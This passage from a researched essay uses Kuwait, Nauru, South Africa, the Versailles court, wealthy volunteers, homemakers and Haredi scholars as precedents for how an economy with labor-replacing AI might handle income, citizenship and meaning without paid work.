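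This fits rentier theory, but earlier emirs also closed the assembly, in 1976 and 1986, and reopened it years later. For decades it gave Kuwaitis a real voice while oil paid for nearly everything. Oil income did not prevent Kuwait from having a parliament, but it may explain why the ruler can close it so easily, since citizens on state salaries risk a great deal by opposing the state and can withhold almost nothing it needs.

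### Losing citizenship

Kuwait has also stripped more than 50,000 people of their nationality in recent years, according to Al-Monitor's *Kuwait strips 415 more of citizenship as crackdown continues* (2026). The government describes this as a campaign against forgery and fraud. Stockwood (2026), in *Revised nationality legislation violates basic human rights requirements*, a report for the Gulf Centre for Human Rights, estimates that 70,000 people have lost their nationality and that 250,000 to 300,000 are affected when their dependents are included. That would be between a sixth and a fifth of 1.5 million citizens. The campaign continued in December, when the government revoked the citizenship of another 33 people, according to Arab Times' *Kuwait Revokes Citizenship of 33 Individuals* (2026).

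Stockwood writes that people often learn of the decision from a list of names in a newspaper and cannot challenge it in court. They lose access to their bank accounts, jobs, pensions, health care and schools until they have valid papers. They have about a year to obtain another nationality, which is practically impossible for someone whose parents or grandparents were already Kuwaiti. Most of the 415 people in the October round had acquired citizenship through a relative, and Gulf media reported that the billionaire Mahmoud Haidar was among them.

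A decree of August 2026 takes away naturalized Kuwaitis' right to vote or stand for election, even if they keep their citizenship, according to Arab Times' *Naturalized Kuwaitis lose vote or poll run* (2026). The National's *Kuwait approves citizenship law amendments stripping naturalised citizens of political rights* (2026) reports that the amendments also widen the grounds for revoking citizenship.

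This part of Kuwait's experience applies most directly to a society without paid work. People who live by selling their labor can usually sell it somewhere else if a government turns against them, but people who get their salary, pension, house and doctor from one state can lose them all on the same day. If a basic income or an equal share of the nation's capital depends on citizenship, whoever decides who is a citizen also decides who receives it.

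A country that lives on resource income also has a stronger incentive than a wage-based one to limit citizenship. A new citizen who only receives a share leaves less for everyone else, whereas one who works adds to the total. Kuwait's government does not give saving money as its reason for withdrawing citizenship, and fraud is a plausible problem where a passport is worth so much, but every withdrawal ends a claim on the budget. Any country where machines produced most of the income would have the same incentive, and its courts and elected parliament would matter more than they do now, when most people have a wage to fall back on.

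### When the oil stops

War between the United States and Iran has largely closed the Strait of Hormuz since about the beginning of March 2026. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have pipelines that bypass the strait, but Kuwait has none. In August, Agence France-Presse reported in Hürriyet Daily News' *'No substitute': Kuwait's future tied to Hormuz Strait fate* that Kuwait's oil sector had been largely paralyzed for months. Kuwait produced slightly more than 2.6 million barrels a day before the war, and the head of its oil company would not disclose how much it could still deliver.

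The rating agency S&P expects Kuwait's economy to shrink by 14.2% in 2026 and its budget deficit to be 25.5% of national output in the year to March 2027 (Arab News, *Kuwait’s AA- rating holds firm despite oil export disruptions, S&P says*, 2026). Kuwait's deficits also have causes other than the war. Oil revenue fell by 29.8% in the year to March 2026, which included only about one month of the war. Losing a whole month's sales would explain little more than a quarter of that fall. Salaries and subsidies together already cost more than the government's entire revenue, so it was paying part of them from borrowing or savings before most of the damage was done.

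The government has so far protected its citizens from the shock. Its 2026–27 budget keeps the subsidies on basic goods (Arab Times, *Subsidies continue to ease Kuwaiti citizens' troubles*, 2026). It has borrowed $25 billion in five years and may borrow more (Arab Times, *Kuwait borrowed $25 billion in the last 5 years*, 2026). By November, several economic indicators were at or near pre-war levels, according to a National Bank of Kuwait report (Al-Anba, *الوطني الاقتصاد الكويتي يتعافى من الضغوط المبدئية المرتبطة بالصراع*, 2026).

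Kuwait can afford this because of its sovereign wealth fund. S&P expects the fund's liquid assets to exceed 600% of annual output, the highest ratio among the countries it rates. The published budget excludes the fund's earnings. A 4% return on assets of that size would equal 24% of annual output, almost enough to cover even this year's deficit. Kuwait could therefore live partly on investment income, as advocates of public funds propose for an automated economy.

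A country with large assets can still run short of cash for salaries. In August 2020, after oil prices collapsed, Kuwait's finance minister told parliament that the treasury could not pay public salaries beyond October. The country had hundreds of billions of dollars abroad, but most of it was in a fund for future generations that the government could not legally draw on, even in an emergency, and parliament had refused to let it borrow.

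Fitch, another rating agency, rates Kuwait highly for its assets but points to weak governance, dependence on oil, costly welfare and a large public sector, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Fitch Affirms Kuwait at 'Aa-', Outlook 'Stable'* (2026). Daoud expects rentier states to survive longer than pessimists think because they are good at finding new rents, including income from sovereign wealth funds. This income is steadier than oil money, but in his view it does nothing for productivity or democracy.

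### Private jobs or cash instead of sinecures

Saudi Arabia has nearly 20 million citizens and far less oil per person than Kuwait, so it cannot put everyone on the public payroll. Instead, it has pushed private employers to hire citizens. Since 2011, a program called Nitaqat has required companies to employ a minimum share of Saudis or lose the right to bring in foreign workers.

The economist Jennifer Peck studied the program's first 16 months by comparing companies just below their quota with companies that had already met it. She estimated that the program put 63,000 more Saudis into private jobs but reduced total private employment by 418,000 and caused about 11,000 companies to close. The private sector therefore lost more than six jobs for each one a Saudi gained. Unemployment among Saudis has since fallen from above 12% to about 7% at the end of 2024, and many more women work, though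 social reforms and heavy government investment also contributed. The government is still short of money, and MEED's *Saudi budget trims spending as debt costs climb* (2026) reports that it is cutting utility subsidies in its 2027 budget.

Quotas like these would work differently alongside labor-replacing AI. Saudi companies need workers, and the state is only changing which workers they hire. A company that could run without people would have to employ citizens it didn't need, so the company would pay for the sinecures instead of the state.

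The political scientist Steffen Hertog proposed in 2017 that the Gulf states pay adult citizens a modest unconditional income and gradually reduce public hiring and energy subsidies. If a government post pays 1,500 dinars a month and a private job pays 1,000, a Kuwaiti who takes the private job loses 500 dinars a month. If the government instead paid every adult citizen 600 dinars and guaranteed no posts, someone with the private job would have 1,600 and someone without it would have 600. The payment would support people while discouraging useful work less than a guaranteed post does.

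Paying 600 dinars a month to each of the roughly 950,000 Kuwaitis old enough to work would cost 6.8 billion dinars a year, less than half of the present salary bill. The rest could pay the teachers, nurses and engineers whose work the country needs. The obstacle is political, since more than 300,000 Kuwaitis hold government posts and many would be worse off. Daoud thinks technical reforms usually fail in rentier states because they ignore the network of privileges that the rents support. Kuwait has not even introduced the value-added tax that the Gulf states agreed on together.

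Kuwait's experience suggests that a society losing its jobs should be careful about replacing them with nominal ones. Nominal jobs are popular and easier to defend to voters than payments. But they are hard to withdraw, they keep people from other work while it exists, and, judging by the absenteeism, they give many of their holders little besides the money.

### Nauru after the phosphate

Nauru is a coral island of 21 square kilometers in the central Pacific, with about 12,000 people. Deposits of phosphate, a raw material for fertilizer, once covered most of it. A commission run by Britain, Australia and New Zealand mined them and paid the islanders little. Nauru became independent in 1968 and soon took over the mines. When phosphate prices surged in the mid-1970s, it had one of the highest incomes per person in the world. Nauruans paid no income tax and had free schools, free health care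 and government jobs. Workers from other Pacific islands and from Hong Kong did much of the mining.

Nauru's government knew that the phosphate would run out, so it put part of the income into a trust, which bought hotels and offices abroad, including a 52-story tower in Melbourne. At its peak around 1990, the trust was worth more than A$1 billion, or about A$143,000 for each of roughly 7,000 Nauruans. A 4% return would have given each of them A$5,700 a year, so even a perfectly managed trust of this size would have left them much poorer once mining ended. Kuwait's fund, at close to $1 trillion, is worth more than $600,000 per citizen.

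The trust was badly managed. Governments borrowed against its assets to cover their deficits, dishonest advisers defrauded it, and public money funded ventures such as a musical about Leonardo da Vinci that closed within weeks of opening in London in 1993. In 2004 receivers seized the Melbourne tower and other property on behalf of an American lender. By then most of the phosphate was gone, and mining had left the island's interior covered in bare limestone pinnacles, where nobody could farm.

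The state nearly collapsed. The Bank of Nauru could not repay its depositors, public servants went months without pay, and in 2005 a creditor repossessed the national airline's last aircraft. The CIA's *World Factbook* estimated unemployment at 90% in 2004. That figure is a rough guess, but the government had been almost the only employer, so there were few other jobs when its money ran out.

Nauru recovered partly by finding other rents, as Daoud would predict. It had sold banking licenses and passports in the 1990s. From 2001 Australia paid it to hold asylum seekers in a detention center, which became a major employer. Later it earned more from selling fishing rights. In the 2011 census, unemployment was about 23%. In 2015 Nauru and foreign donors set up a new trust fund, which they control jointly.

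Nauruans were already in poor health while the money lasted. In 1975 and 1976, near the height of the boom, the Australian diabetes researcher Paul Zimmet and his colleagues tested Nauruan adults and found that about a third had diabetes, one of the highest rates recorded until then. Men's life expectancy was only about 50, and heart disease, diabetes and road accidents were common causes of early death. Within a generation, wealth had replaced fishing and gardening with imported food and cars. Other Pacific peoples also developed diabetes as they adopted similar diets, and many of them worked for a living, so idleness cannot be the whole explanation. But an income large enough to make physical effort unnecessary probably sped up the change.

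For a country living on income from AI, Nauru's loss of its trust fund is a more relevant precedent than the exhaustion of its phosphate, because AI would not run out. Nauru had an elected parliament throughout, unlike Kuwait today, but its voters did not prevent the losses. Its governments seldom lasted long, the trust published little about its finances, and ministers could borrow against the fund's assets without much scrutiny. Norway avoids such losses partly by limiting how much its politicians may withdraw from its own fund each year.

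## Lasting mass unemployment in a democracy: South Africa

Kuwait can afford to support citizens whose work it does not need, but South Africa has far more people without paid work and far less money to support them. It is a middle-income country of about 65 million people that has held free elections since apartheid, the system of white minority rule and racial segregation, ended in 1994.

In the third quarter of 2026, Statistics South Africa, the national statistics office, counted 16.8 million employed people, 8.6 million unemployed and 17.0 million outside the labor force, according to SAnews' *Unemployment marginally increases in third quarter* (2026). The official unemployment rate was 33.7%, or 44.0% if it includes people who would take a job but have stopped looking and a few others on the edge of the labor market. Among people aged 15 to 34, the official rate was 47.3%. The employment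 rate was 39.7%, according to Daily Trust's *South Africa's Unemployment Rate Rises to 33.7 Percent* (2026). The rate among Kuwaiti citizens is higher, at about 45%.

### Three decades below half

These figures are not the result of a recent crisis. *Why Has Unemployment Risen in the New South Africa?* (Banerjee, Galiani and colleagues, 2008) uses national household surveys to trace employment over the first decade of democracy. The table adds the 2026 figures, which cover a slightly wider age group and use somewhat different definitions, so small differences between the two periods mean little.

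| Year | Official unemployment rate | Rate including people not searching | Employment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 15.6% | 28.2% | 43.3% |
| 2001 | 30.3% | 42.5% | 41.4% |
| 2005 | 26.7% | 41.1% | 41.9% |
| 2026 | 33.7% | 44.0% | 39.7% |

The employment rate peaked at about 46% in 2008, so at any given time since the country became a democracy, most working-age South Africans have had no paid work.

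The official unemployment rate doubled between 1995 and 2001, but the employment rate fell by only two percentage points. Much of the rise in unemployment came from people, especially black women, who began to look for work after apartheid. Mass joblessness existed before this rise, but the official rate excluded many jobless people because they were not looking for work. Banerjee and colleagues calculate that if the share of people in the labor force had stayed at its 1995 level, the unemployment rate would have been about the same in 2005 as ten years earlier.

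Employment grew, but more slowly than the labor force. *The South African labour market, 1995–2015* puts the increase at about 65 jobs for every 100 people who joined the labor force. The number of unemployed people rose from 1.7 million in 1994 to 7.9 million in 2023, according to *30-Year Macroeconomic Overview of South Africa*, a brief by the BER, an economic research bureau at Stellenbosch University.

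### Why the jobs did not come

Some of the causes of South Africa's unemployment resemble automation. Agriculture's share of employment fell from 33% in 1970 to 11% in 2005, mining's share halved, and employers in other industries increasingly wanted skilled workers. In 2005 the unemployment rate was 3.3% among university graduates and 30.4% among people who had not finished secondary school.

Other causes are particular to South Africa. Apartheid governments forced black people to live far from business centers and gave them inferior schools, and the cost of transport still makes it hard to look for a job. Unions kept their members' pay up, and Banerjee and colleagues think the wage cuts needed to employ everyone would have been too large for voters to accept. In 2023, unemployment was 36% among black South Africans and 8% among white South Africans, according to GroundUp's *How unemployment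 has changed since 2000*.

South Africa still has work for people to do. It needs more nurses, builders and police officers than it can pay for, and it loses whatever the unemployed might have produced. In an economy with labor-replacing AI, machines would produce those things anyway. South Africa can show how people and politics respond when jobs are missing, but it is a poor guide to whether a society could produce enough with most people out of work.

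### Living on grants and relatives

The state supports poor people mainly with monthly cash grants, which it funds from taxes and pays regardless of past contributions. *Sassa to Spend R290-Billion On Social Grants This Year* (Damons, 2026) gives the number of recipients and the value of each grant for 2026–27. The last column of the table is the product of these two figures.

| Grant | Recipients | Monthly payment | Yearly cost |
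|---|---|---|---|
| Old age | 4.2 million | R2,400 | R121 billion |
| Child support | 12.3 million | R580 | R86 billion |
| Disability | 1.1 million | R2,400 | R32 billion |
| Social Relief of Distress | 8.2 million | R370 | R36 billion |

About 40% of South Africans receive a grant, up from a quarter in 2006. The system costs just under R290 billion a year, which was 3.6% of national income in 2025–26, compared with 2.8% in 2006–07. Its share of government spending has stayed at about 11%, however.

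Until 2020, a healthy adult of working age could get no grant. The government introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant that year as a temporary measure during the Covid-19 pandemic, and it has extended the grant repeatedly, most recently until March 2028. The grant is R370 a month, roughly $20. Statistics South Africa estimated in 2024 that a person needed R796 a month just to buy enough food.

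Nobody can live on the relief grant alone, so jobless adults depend on relatives. If a grandmother lives with two unemployed adults and two children, and all five qualify for their grants, the household gets R4,300 a month, or R860 each. When she dies, the other four get R1,900, or R475 each. Her old-age pension in practice serves as the family's unemployment benefit.

In many poor countries, people without a formal job sell food, repair things or drive a taxi. That is less common in South Africa. BER estimates that informal work, including farm and domestic work, makes up about a third of jobs there, compared with just over half in other upper-middle-income countries. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that crime and the cost of starting a business limit informal work.

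### What the money does

As the grants grew, the share of people below Statistics South Africa's upper poverty line fell from 66.6% in 2006 to 55.5% in 2015. Grants probably account for part of the decline, as the government extended child support to older children between 2009 and 2012. But the economy was also growing quickly at the start of this period, and a payment of R580 reduces poverty for more people than it lifts above the line.

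The evidence on health is stronger because researchers could compare similar families. In the early 1990s, the government raised black South Africans' pensions to the level of white people's, which brought some households about twice the typical income per person. The economist Esther Duflo found in 2003 that girls who lived with a woman receiving the pension were better nourished, as measured by weight and height. She found little effect on boys, and no effect on girls or boys when a man received the pension. A society that lives on transfers therefore has to consider who in the household receives them.

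Grants might also discourage people from working. The economists Marianne Bertrand, Sendhil Mullainathan and Douglas Miller found in 2003 that working-age adults worked less when they lived with a pensioner. But they compared different households at one moment and left out relatives who had moved away. Cally Ardington, Anne Case and Victoria Hosegood followed the same households over time and included migrants. They found in 2009 that adults became slightly more likely to work after a relative began to draw a pension, mostly because they left home to find a job. The pension helped pay for the move, and grandparents could look after the children.

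The relief grant is a more direct test, since it goes to the unemployed. Bhorat, Köhler and de Villiers (2023) compared changes in employment among people who received it with changes among similar people who did not. According to an account of the study in Polity (2023), recipients were 8.6 percentage points more likely to have a job after an extra three months on the grant, but the effect then faded and was indistinguishable from zero after a year. The study found no robust evidence that the grant affected job search. In *The labour market effects of cash transfers to the unemployed*, Bhorat and Köhler (2024) used newer methods and found that recipients were more likely to look for work, try to start a business and have a job.

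Researchers who revisited the question in Polity (2026) call these effects modest and short-lived. They also note that the data come from 2020, when the pandemic had disrupted the labor market and the grant had different rules. None of this suggests that R370 a month makes people idle, but a payment that small could hardly do so. The findings are therefore weak evidence about the effects of a payment large enough to live on.

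### Unrest, crime and trust

In July 2021, riots and looting followed the jailing of former president Jacob Zuma for contempt of court. More than 350 people died. The relief grant had lapsed at the end of April, and the government announced its return during the cleanup. This sequence fits Eibl and Hertog's argument that rulers spend on welfare when they fear a revolt.

The evidence that unemployment caused the riots is weaker. Zuma's supporters helped to start them, and the police were slow to respond. Almost all the violence took place in two of the nine provinces, Gauteng and Zuma's home province of KwaZulu-Natal. The Eastern Cape, which has the highest unemployment rate in the country (40% in 2023, against 30% in KwaZulu-Natal), stayed largely calm. Mass joblessness probably made it easier to recruit looters once others had started the unrest.

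Unemployment is also only loosely linked to crime. South Africa's murder rate fell from about 67 per 100,000 people in 1994 to about 30 in 2011, although unemployment rose for much of that time. By 2022–23 the rate was back up to about 45, one of the highest in the world. Guns, gangs, poor policing and the violence of the apartheid years all affect it, and no one can cleanly separate their effects from those of unemployment.

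Similarly, although unemployment stayed very high, life expectancy rose from about 54 years in the mid-2000s to about 66 in 2024, mainly because the state began to provide HIV treatment.

Unemployment has a clearer effect on what people think of their government. In a survey by the research network Afrobarometer, cited by GroundUp, 54% of South Africans aged 18 to 35 named unemployment as the country's most serious problem. Afrobarometer also found in 2021 that about two-thirds of South Africans would give up elections for an unelected government that could provide jobs, housing and security.

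### Voting without work

South Africans have not given up elections. In 2024 the African National Congress (ANC), which had governed since 1994, lost its national majority, accepted the result and formed a coalition. In the local elections of November 2026, the number of councils it controls fell from 122 to 54 out of 213 (Steyn 2026, *Turnout Up, ANC Down, and a Wave of Coalitions*). The Electoral Commission declared the vote free and fair (allAfrica 2026, *Electoral Commission Declares Local Govt Elections 2026 Free and Fair*).

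About 52% of registered voters turned out for the local elections, up from 46% in 2021, but they made up only 34% of all adults. Mashishi (2026) reports in *Suburban surge drives local election turnout while townships lag* that turnout in Gauteng, the province around Johannesburg, was lower in townships than in suburbs. Townships are the mostly black, poorer areas that apartheid created, and fewer people there have paid work.

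The poor still have influence. More than 60% of government spending goes to what South Africans call the "social wage", which includes schools, clinics and housing as well as grants (Schutters 2026, *Treasury faces major obstacles on road to social grant reform*). Governments have protected it through several budget crises. A democracy can evidently keep holding elections and paying grants for thirty years while most working-age people have no job.

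This is encouraging but limited evidence for a society without paid work, because the state still needs the 16.8 million people who have jobs. Many of them support jobless relatives and so have their own reason to defend the grants.

### A rightful share

The best-known argument that something new is emerging from this is *Give a Man a Fish* (2015), by the American anthropologist James Ferguson. The title reverses the proverb that it is better to teach a man to fish than to give him a fish. Ferguson points out that modern fishing fleets need few workers. A man who learned to fish would still need a boat, a license and buyers, and would probably end up as another unemployed fisherman. Ferguson argues that he needs a share of the catch.

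Ferguson thinks southern Africa's grants have begun to treat people as owners of such a share. People receive a rightful share because they belong to a society whose wealth earlier generations built together, in South Africa's case often in the mines and for very little pay. Unlike charity, it doesn't put them in anyone's debt, and unlike a wage, it isn't payment for work. He compares it to the meat in hunting societies where anyone in camp can demand some and owes no thanks for it. He also argues that people without jobs are seldom idle. They maintain their claim on other people's income through what he calls distributive labor, such as visiting relatives, helping at funerals and looking after a pensioner.

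Campaigners have made similar claims since at least 2002, when a government-appointed committee recommended working toward a basic income grant. More recently, the Institute for Economic Justice and the #PayTheGrants movement challenged the rules of the relief grant in court. In January 2025 the High Court found several of the rules unconstitutional and ordered the government to raise the grant progressively. The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal has yet to rule (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*). Unemployed people are claiming income as a right, much as Ferguson described.

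The government does not seem to share the idea. When the Department of Social Development presented a draft policy on basic income support in November 2024, the Cabinet sent it back and asked for stronger links to employment. President Cyril Ramaphosa promised early in 2026 to make the relief grant permanent, but in the October budget statement the finance minister extended it by one year and did not mention the promise (GroundUp, *SRD Grant Extended for Another Year, Minister Announces*, 2026).

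Many voters may agree with the Cabinet. Jeremy Seekings, a political sociologist at the University of Cape Town, has found that South Africans, like Europeans, consider the old and the sick much more deserving than healthy adults without work. The grants reflect this, paying R2,400 to the old and the sick and R370 to healthy adults without work. Other critics accept the principle but doubt how much cash can do by itself. In *Money from Nothing* (2015), the anthropologist Deborah James describes moneylenders who kept borrowers' bank cards and withdrew their wages or grants on the day they arrived, so part of the money went to creditors.

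The most serious objection is that Ferguson says much about distribution and little about production. Paying the 8.2 million people on the relief grant as much as pensioners receive would raise its annual cost from R36 billion to about R236 billion, and all grants together would take about 6% of national income. Only about 7 million South Africans file income tax returns, and the Treasury already doubts that the country can afford permanent income support. An economy with labor-replacing AI would remove most of this difficulty because there would be far more to share, so Ferguson's case is stronger for a rich automated society than for South Africa.

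Even with abundance, a society would have to decide who belongs. Mobs killed more than 60 people in attacks on foreigners in 2008, and Daily Trust reports that a new wave of hostility has driven Nigerians out of the country and closed businesses that employed South Africans. After marches against unregulated migration in June 2026, the Cabinet thanked the peaceful protesters and described its progress on workplace inspections and deportations (GCIS, *Full Statement on the Cabinet meeting of Wednesday, 1 July 2026*, 2026). Ferguson later argued, in *Presence and Social Obligation* (2021), that people should have a claim to a share because they are present in a place, whether or not they are citizens, but South African politics is moving the other way.

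## Groups that have lived without paid work

Few jobless South Africans chose their situation, but some groups in other societies have lived without paid work and kept the respect of their own people. Courtiers, rich men's wives, homemakers and religious scholars all did so in economies where other people worked. These groups are therefore no evidence about whether a society without workers could feed itself, but they are better evidence about daily life without paid work, because they had to fill their time and win respect without a job.

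Free grain did not free the citizens of ancient Rome from work, although writers on basic income often include them among groups that lived without it. From 58 BC, adult male citizens living in the city could collect about 33 kilograms of wheat a month. That was more than one man could eat, but only about half of what a family of four needed, and it did not cover rent, oil, clothes or fuel. Most recipients therefore kept working as porters, builders, craftsmen and shopkeepers. The Roman biographer Suetonius wrote that the emperor Augustus planned to hand out grain tickets only three times a year, because monthly collections called people away from their business too often. Farmers in Sicily, North Africa and Egypt supplied most of the grain as taxes or rent.

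### Collier's warning

Some economists expect human relationships to stay valuable once machines can do everything else. Alex Imas's relational sector is one version of that idea. Clara Collier (2026), in *After Work, We'll Have Each Other*, finds the forecast plausible but dislikes it.

Collier thinks people can live meaningful lives without jobs, since for most of history hardly anyone looked for meaning in work. But Collier also thinks people need the respect of others, and that a job lets them earn it from strangers by doing something well. Without jobs, a person's standing comes from family, friends and allies. Each member's behavior then affects the reputation of the whole group, so members watch each other, gossip, punish anyone who is different and keep outsiders out.

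Collier borrows part of this argument from Adam Smith and other eighteenth-century Scottish philosophers, who thought markets had made real friendship possible. In their view, once people could support themselves without relatives or allies, they no longer had to treat every relationship as a bargain and could choose friends they liked.

Collier cites a collection of life stories as evidence that jobs provide respect. The US government paid unemployed writers to collect them from thousands of elderly Americans in the late 1930s. Researchers who analyzed the stories in 2025 found that work was as prominent in them as family and community. Few of these people cared whether their job was a true vocation. They were proud of their skills, of work done well and of recognition from bosses and colleagues. But they grew up in a country where people admired hard work, so their memories are a poor guide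 to what people would value in a society that didn't need it.

Collier argues that the societies she describes were conformist because their members depended on the group for respect, but the reason may have been that they depended on it for money. A government could address financial dependence by paying everyone an income that nobody could take away, but money alone would not stop people from depending on the group for respect.

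### The court at Versailles

Collier's main example is the court of Louis XIV, who kept France's leading nobles around him at Versailles until his death in 1715. The nobles lived on rents and dues from peasants and on pensions and offices from the king. One of them, the duc de Saint-Simon, left thousands of pages of memoirs, many of them about rank. Collier writes that Saint-Simon spent much of his life in disputes over questions such as whether magistrates could wear a certain cap in the presence of dukes.

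Courtiers had plenty to do. They went to plays, operas, balls and feasts, often to see who else was there and what their clothes implied about their loyalties. Ceremony began when the king got out of bed. Who could enter the room and who could hand him his shirt depended on rank, and in the evening he honored a courtier by letting him hold the candlestick.

In *The Court Society*, the German sociologist Norbert Elias explained why nobles put up with this. They had to spend according to their rank, whatever their income, and could lose their noble status if they went into retail trade. Many fell into debt, and the king's favor was the main way out. Louis also noticed who stayed away. When someone asked him for a favor on behalf of an absent noble, he might answer that he never saw the man.

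Even people who hated the ceremonies could not easily drop them, because each privilege supported someone's rank. Elias retells a story in which Marie Antoinette, queen two generations later, stood undressed and shivering while her chemise passed from lady to lady because each new arrival outranked the last.

Elias attributes the conformity and obsession with status at Versailles largely to money and power. Louis XIV controlled the pensions, and he wanted the nobles where he could see them because some had rebelled when he was a child. Most French nobles never lived at court, and many of those who did had come for what the king could give them.

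Collier accepts that Saint-Simon was an extreme case and that centuries of feudal custom had shaped his world. She finds the same preoccupation with gossip in the memoirs of Catherine the Great and in the historian Antoine Lilti's research on Paris salons. But advancement at the Russian court also depended on a single ruler, so a reader of Catherine's memoirs cannot separate the need for respect from the need for favor.

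### Rich women in an American city

*Women of the Upper Class* (1984), by the sociologist Susan Ostrander, is a study of women from old, wealthy families in a Midwestern city. The women had grown up without any expectation that they would earn money. Their husbands had jobs, though for some the job was only managing the family fortune. According to Ostrander, the women spent their time as wives, mothers, club members and community volunteers.

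Rich wives without paid jobs entertained, supported their husbands and made sure that their children married suitable people. This left many hours free, especially once the children were at boarding school, and the women spent most of that time volunteering. They sat on the boards of the opera, the symphony, hospitals and charities, where they mainly raised money from other rich people. Most enjoyed the work, some because it gave them responsibility that they weren't qualified to have in a paid profession. About a third disliked it but thought it was their duty.

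Several of the women Ostrander interviewed doubted that they had achieved anything. One said she got her satisfaction from "that illusion of being useful", and another admitted that a lot of her volunteering was busy work. Collier finds this disturbing because these women could have done almost anything with their time and chose an obligation they did not believe in.

The women's doubts are weak evidence that their work was useless, since hospitals and orchestras do need donations and people with paid jobs often have the same doubts. *Labors of Love*, a 2008 Wilson Quarterly article about volunteering, describes how capitalist societies often admire volunteers as people but place little value on their work. This attitude may have influenced the women. In a society where hardly anyone was paid, the lack of a salary might no longer make an activity seem less serious.

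Volunteering may be one of the better substitutes for a job. In *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World*, a 2025 chapter on income and meaning, Betsey Stevenson cites a Japanese government survey that asked people how strongly they felt a purpose in life. Their sense of purpose was much more strongly correlated with volunteering and community activities than with income, but people who already have a strong sense of purpose may be more likely to volunteer.

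People also tend to volunteer when someone asks them. The Wilson Quarterly reports that nearly two-thirds of Americans with household incomes above $75,000 had been asked, compared with a third of those with incomes below $25,000. If jobs disappeared, the people with the fewest connections might be left out of volunteering too.

The women's social world was narrow. They all belonged to the same few clubs, and one woman who had married into a leading family twenty years earlier still described herself as an outsider. Many did not want their charities' paid managers, or the people the charities served, to have too much influence. Collier concludes that the women's lives were limited but not bad.

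She also takes these women as proof that people with every material comfort still fall back on family and class when they have no work. But their comfort depended on their husbands and families, so a woman who broke the rules risked her marriage, her children's prospects and her income as well as her friends' good opinion.

### Homemakers and their machines

Homemakers are a much larger group who worked hard without pay. They are relevant because machines took over many of their tasks while their income, which came from their husbands' wages, stayed the same.

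Household machines did not save much time at first. In 1974 the sociologist Joann Vanek compared surveys in which American women recorded how they spent their days. Full-time homemakers did about 52 hours of housework a week in the 1920s and 55 in the 1960s, although many had acquired washing machines, vacuum cleaners and refrigerators in between. Stevenson explains that as the technology improved, families came to expect cleaner houses, whiter laundry and more elaborate meals, and women took over at home some of the work that servants or commercial laundries had done.

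Women's unpaid household work fell mostly after 1965. The economist Valerie Ramey estimated in 2009 that women of working age did about six fewer hours a week in 1965 than in 1900, and another twelve fewer by 2005. Her figures include women with jobs, who did less housework, so part of the decline came from women leaving full-time homemaking. American mothers did 32 hours of housework a week in 1965, more than mothers and fathers together did in 2011.

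As housework became less necessary, some women began to wonder what it was for. Betty Friedan called this "the problem that has no name" in *The Feminine Mystique* (1963). She had first surveyed her former classmates at Smith, an elite women's college, and many described an emptiness they could not explain. She wanted women to use the time they saved for education, civic life, creative work and, in many cases, a paid job.

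Stevenson notes that the share of American women in the labor force rose from under a third to 60% by the end of the century. That fits Friedan's account, but women's wages, contraception and the law were also changing, and a job gave a wife money of her own. Until 1974, American lenders could legally refuse credit to a married woman without her husband's signature. The feminist Germaine Greer thought paid work was too narrow a remedy, because it replaced perfect housekeeping with career success as the measure of a woman's worth.

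Friedan's classmates were unusually well educated, and broader surveys do not show that homemakers were generally miserable:

- The sociologist James Wright examined six national surveys from 1971 to 1976 and found no consistent difference in life satisfaction between American housewives and women with jobs.
- Judith Treas and colleagues compared married women in 28 countries in 2011. Homemakers were slightly happier than wives who worked full time, and about as happy as those who worked part time.
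- In a Gallup poll of American women in 2012, 28% of stay-at-home mothers reported depression, compared with 17% of mothers with jobs.

The Gallup result is the outlier. The stay-at-home mothers Gallup surveyed included many poor women who may have wanted a job but could not find one or pay for child care, and depression can also keep people from working. The surveys as a whole suggest that adults without paid work can be about as happy as others if they have a secure income and a role that people around them value. Stevenson and the economist Justin Wolfers also found that American women became less happy, on average, in the decades when they moved into paid work.

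Appliances did not take over raising children, so homemakers of the 1960s still had that work to do. Stevenson expects AI to affect office workers much as appliances affected homemakers, first by raising standards and later by making their skills seem less valuable.

### Haredi men who study

The largest group today that honors men for not earning is probably Israel's Haredim, or ultra-Orthodox Jews. Many Haredi men study religious law full time, first in a yeshiva and, after they marry, in a kollel. In the *Annual Statistical Report on Ultra-Orthodox (Haredi) Society in Israel*, Cahaner and Malach (2025) count about 1.45 million Haredim, 14% of the population. They also count 169,366 yeshiva and kollel students in 2023, 83% more than ten years earlier.

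Among Haredi Jews aged 25 to 66, 54% of men and 81% of women have a job. If there are equal numbers of men and women in that age group, about two-thirds of the group does paid work. Many of the men live without paid work, partly because their wives have jobs.

A third of Haredi families live below the poverty line, compared with 14% among other Jewish Israelis, and Haredi households pay only a third as much in income tax, social security and health insurance. But relatives, charities and interest-free loan funds soften the effects of poverty, and Haredi households are less likely than Israeli households in general to go short of food. About a quarter of Haredim are satisfied with their finances, close to the figure for other Jews.

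Religion may help explain why. Stevenson cites a study of 132 countries in which people in poorer countries were more likely to say their lives had an important purpose. The difference disappeared when the researchers accounted for religious belief. A kollel student also has a fixed timetable, colleagues and a respected position, which provide most of the latent functions of work.

The community is good at passing on its way of life. Haredi women averaged 6.5 children each in 2021–23, against 2.2 for other Jewish women, and 57% of Haredim are under 20. However, fertility is falling. A more recent estimate in Ynet's *One in eight Israelis is Haredi; decline in birth rates continues* is 6.1, the lowest in 43 years.

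Haredi boys get little preparation for other work. Only 16% take any of the national school-leaving exams, compared with 77% of Haredi girls. If the state and their wives stopped supporting them, many of the men would have little to offer an employer.

### Why fathers of poor families keep studying

In *Sect, Subsidy, and Sacrifice* (2000), the economist Eli Berman calculated that the share of Haredi men aged 25 to 54 who studied full time and did no paid work rose from 41% in 1980 to 60% in 1996. He found that Haredi men studied until the age of 40 on average.

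*Subsidized Sacrifice* (Berman, 1999) also breaks down the income of families whose fathers were studying. In 1995, these families had an average income of about $1,150 a month, 42% of what a typical two-parent family had, and an average of 4.5 children at home. Earnings, almost all from the wife, made up only 18% of their income. Student stipends supplied 39% and child allowances 32%.

The military draft does not fully explain why many Haredi men in Israel choose full-time religious study over paid work. Israel conscripts most young Jewish men but for decades excused those who studied full time, and a student who took even a part-time job became liable to serve. At the time of Berman's research, the exemption became permanent at 41, or at 35 for a man with five children. Yet 46% of Haredi men aged 41 to 45 were still studying, when they could have taken a job without risking the draft. A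 student of 35 could have earned more than twice his stipend by working.

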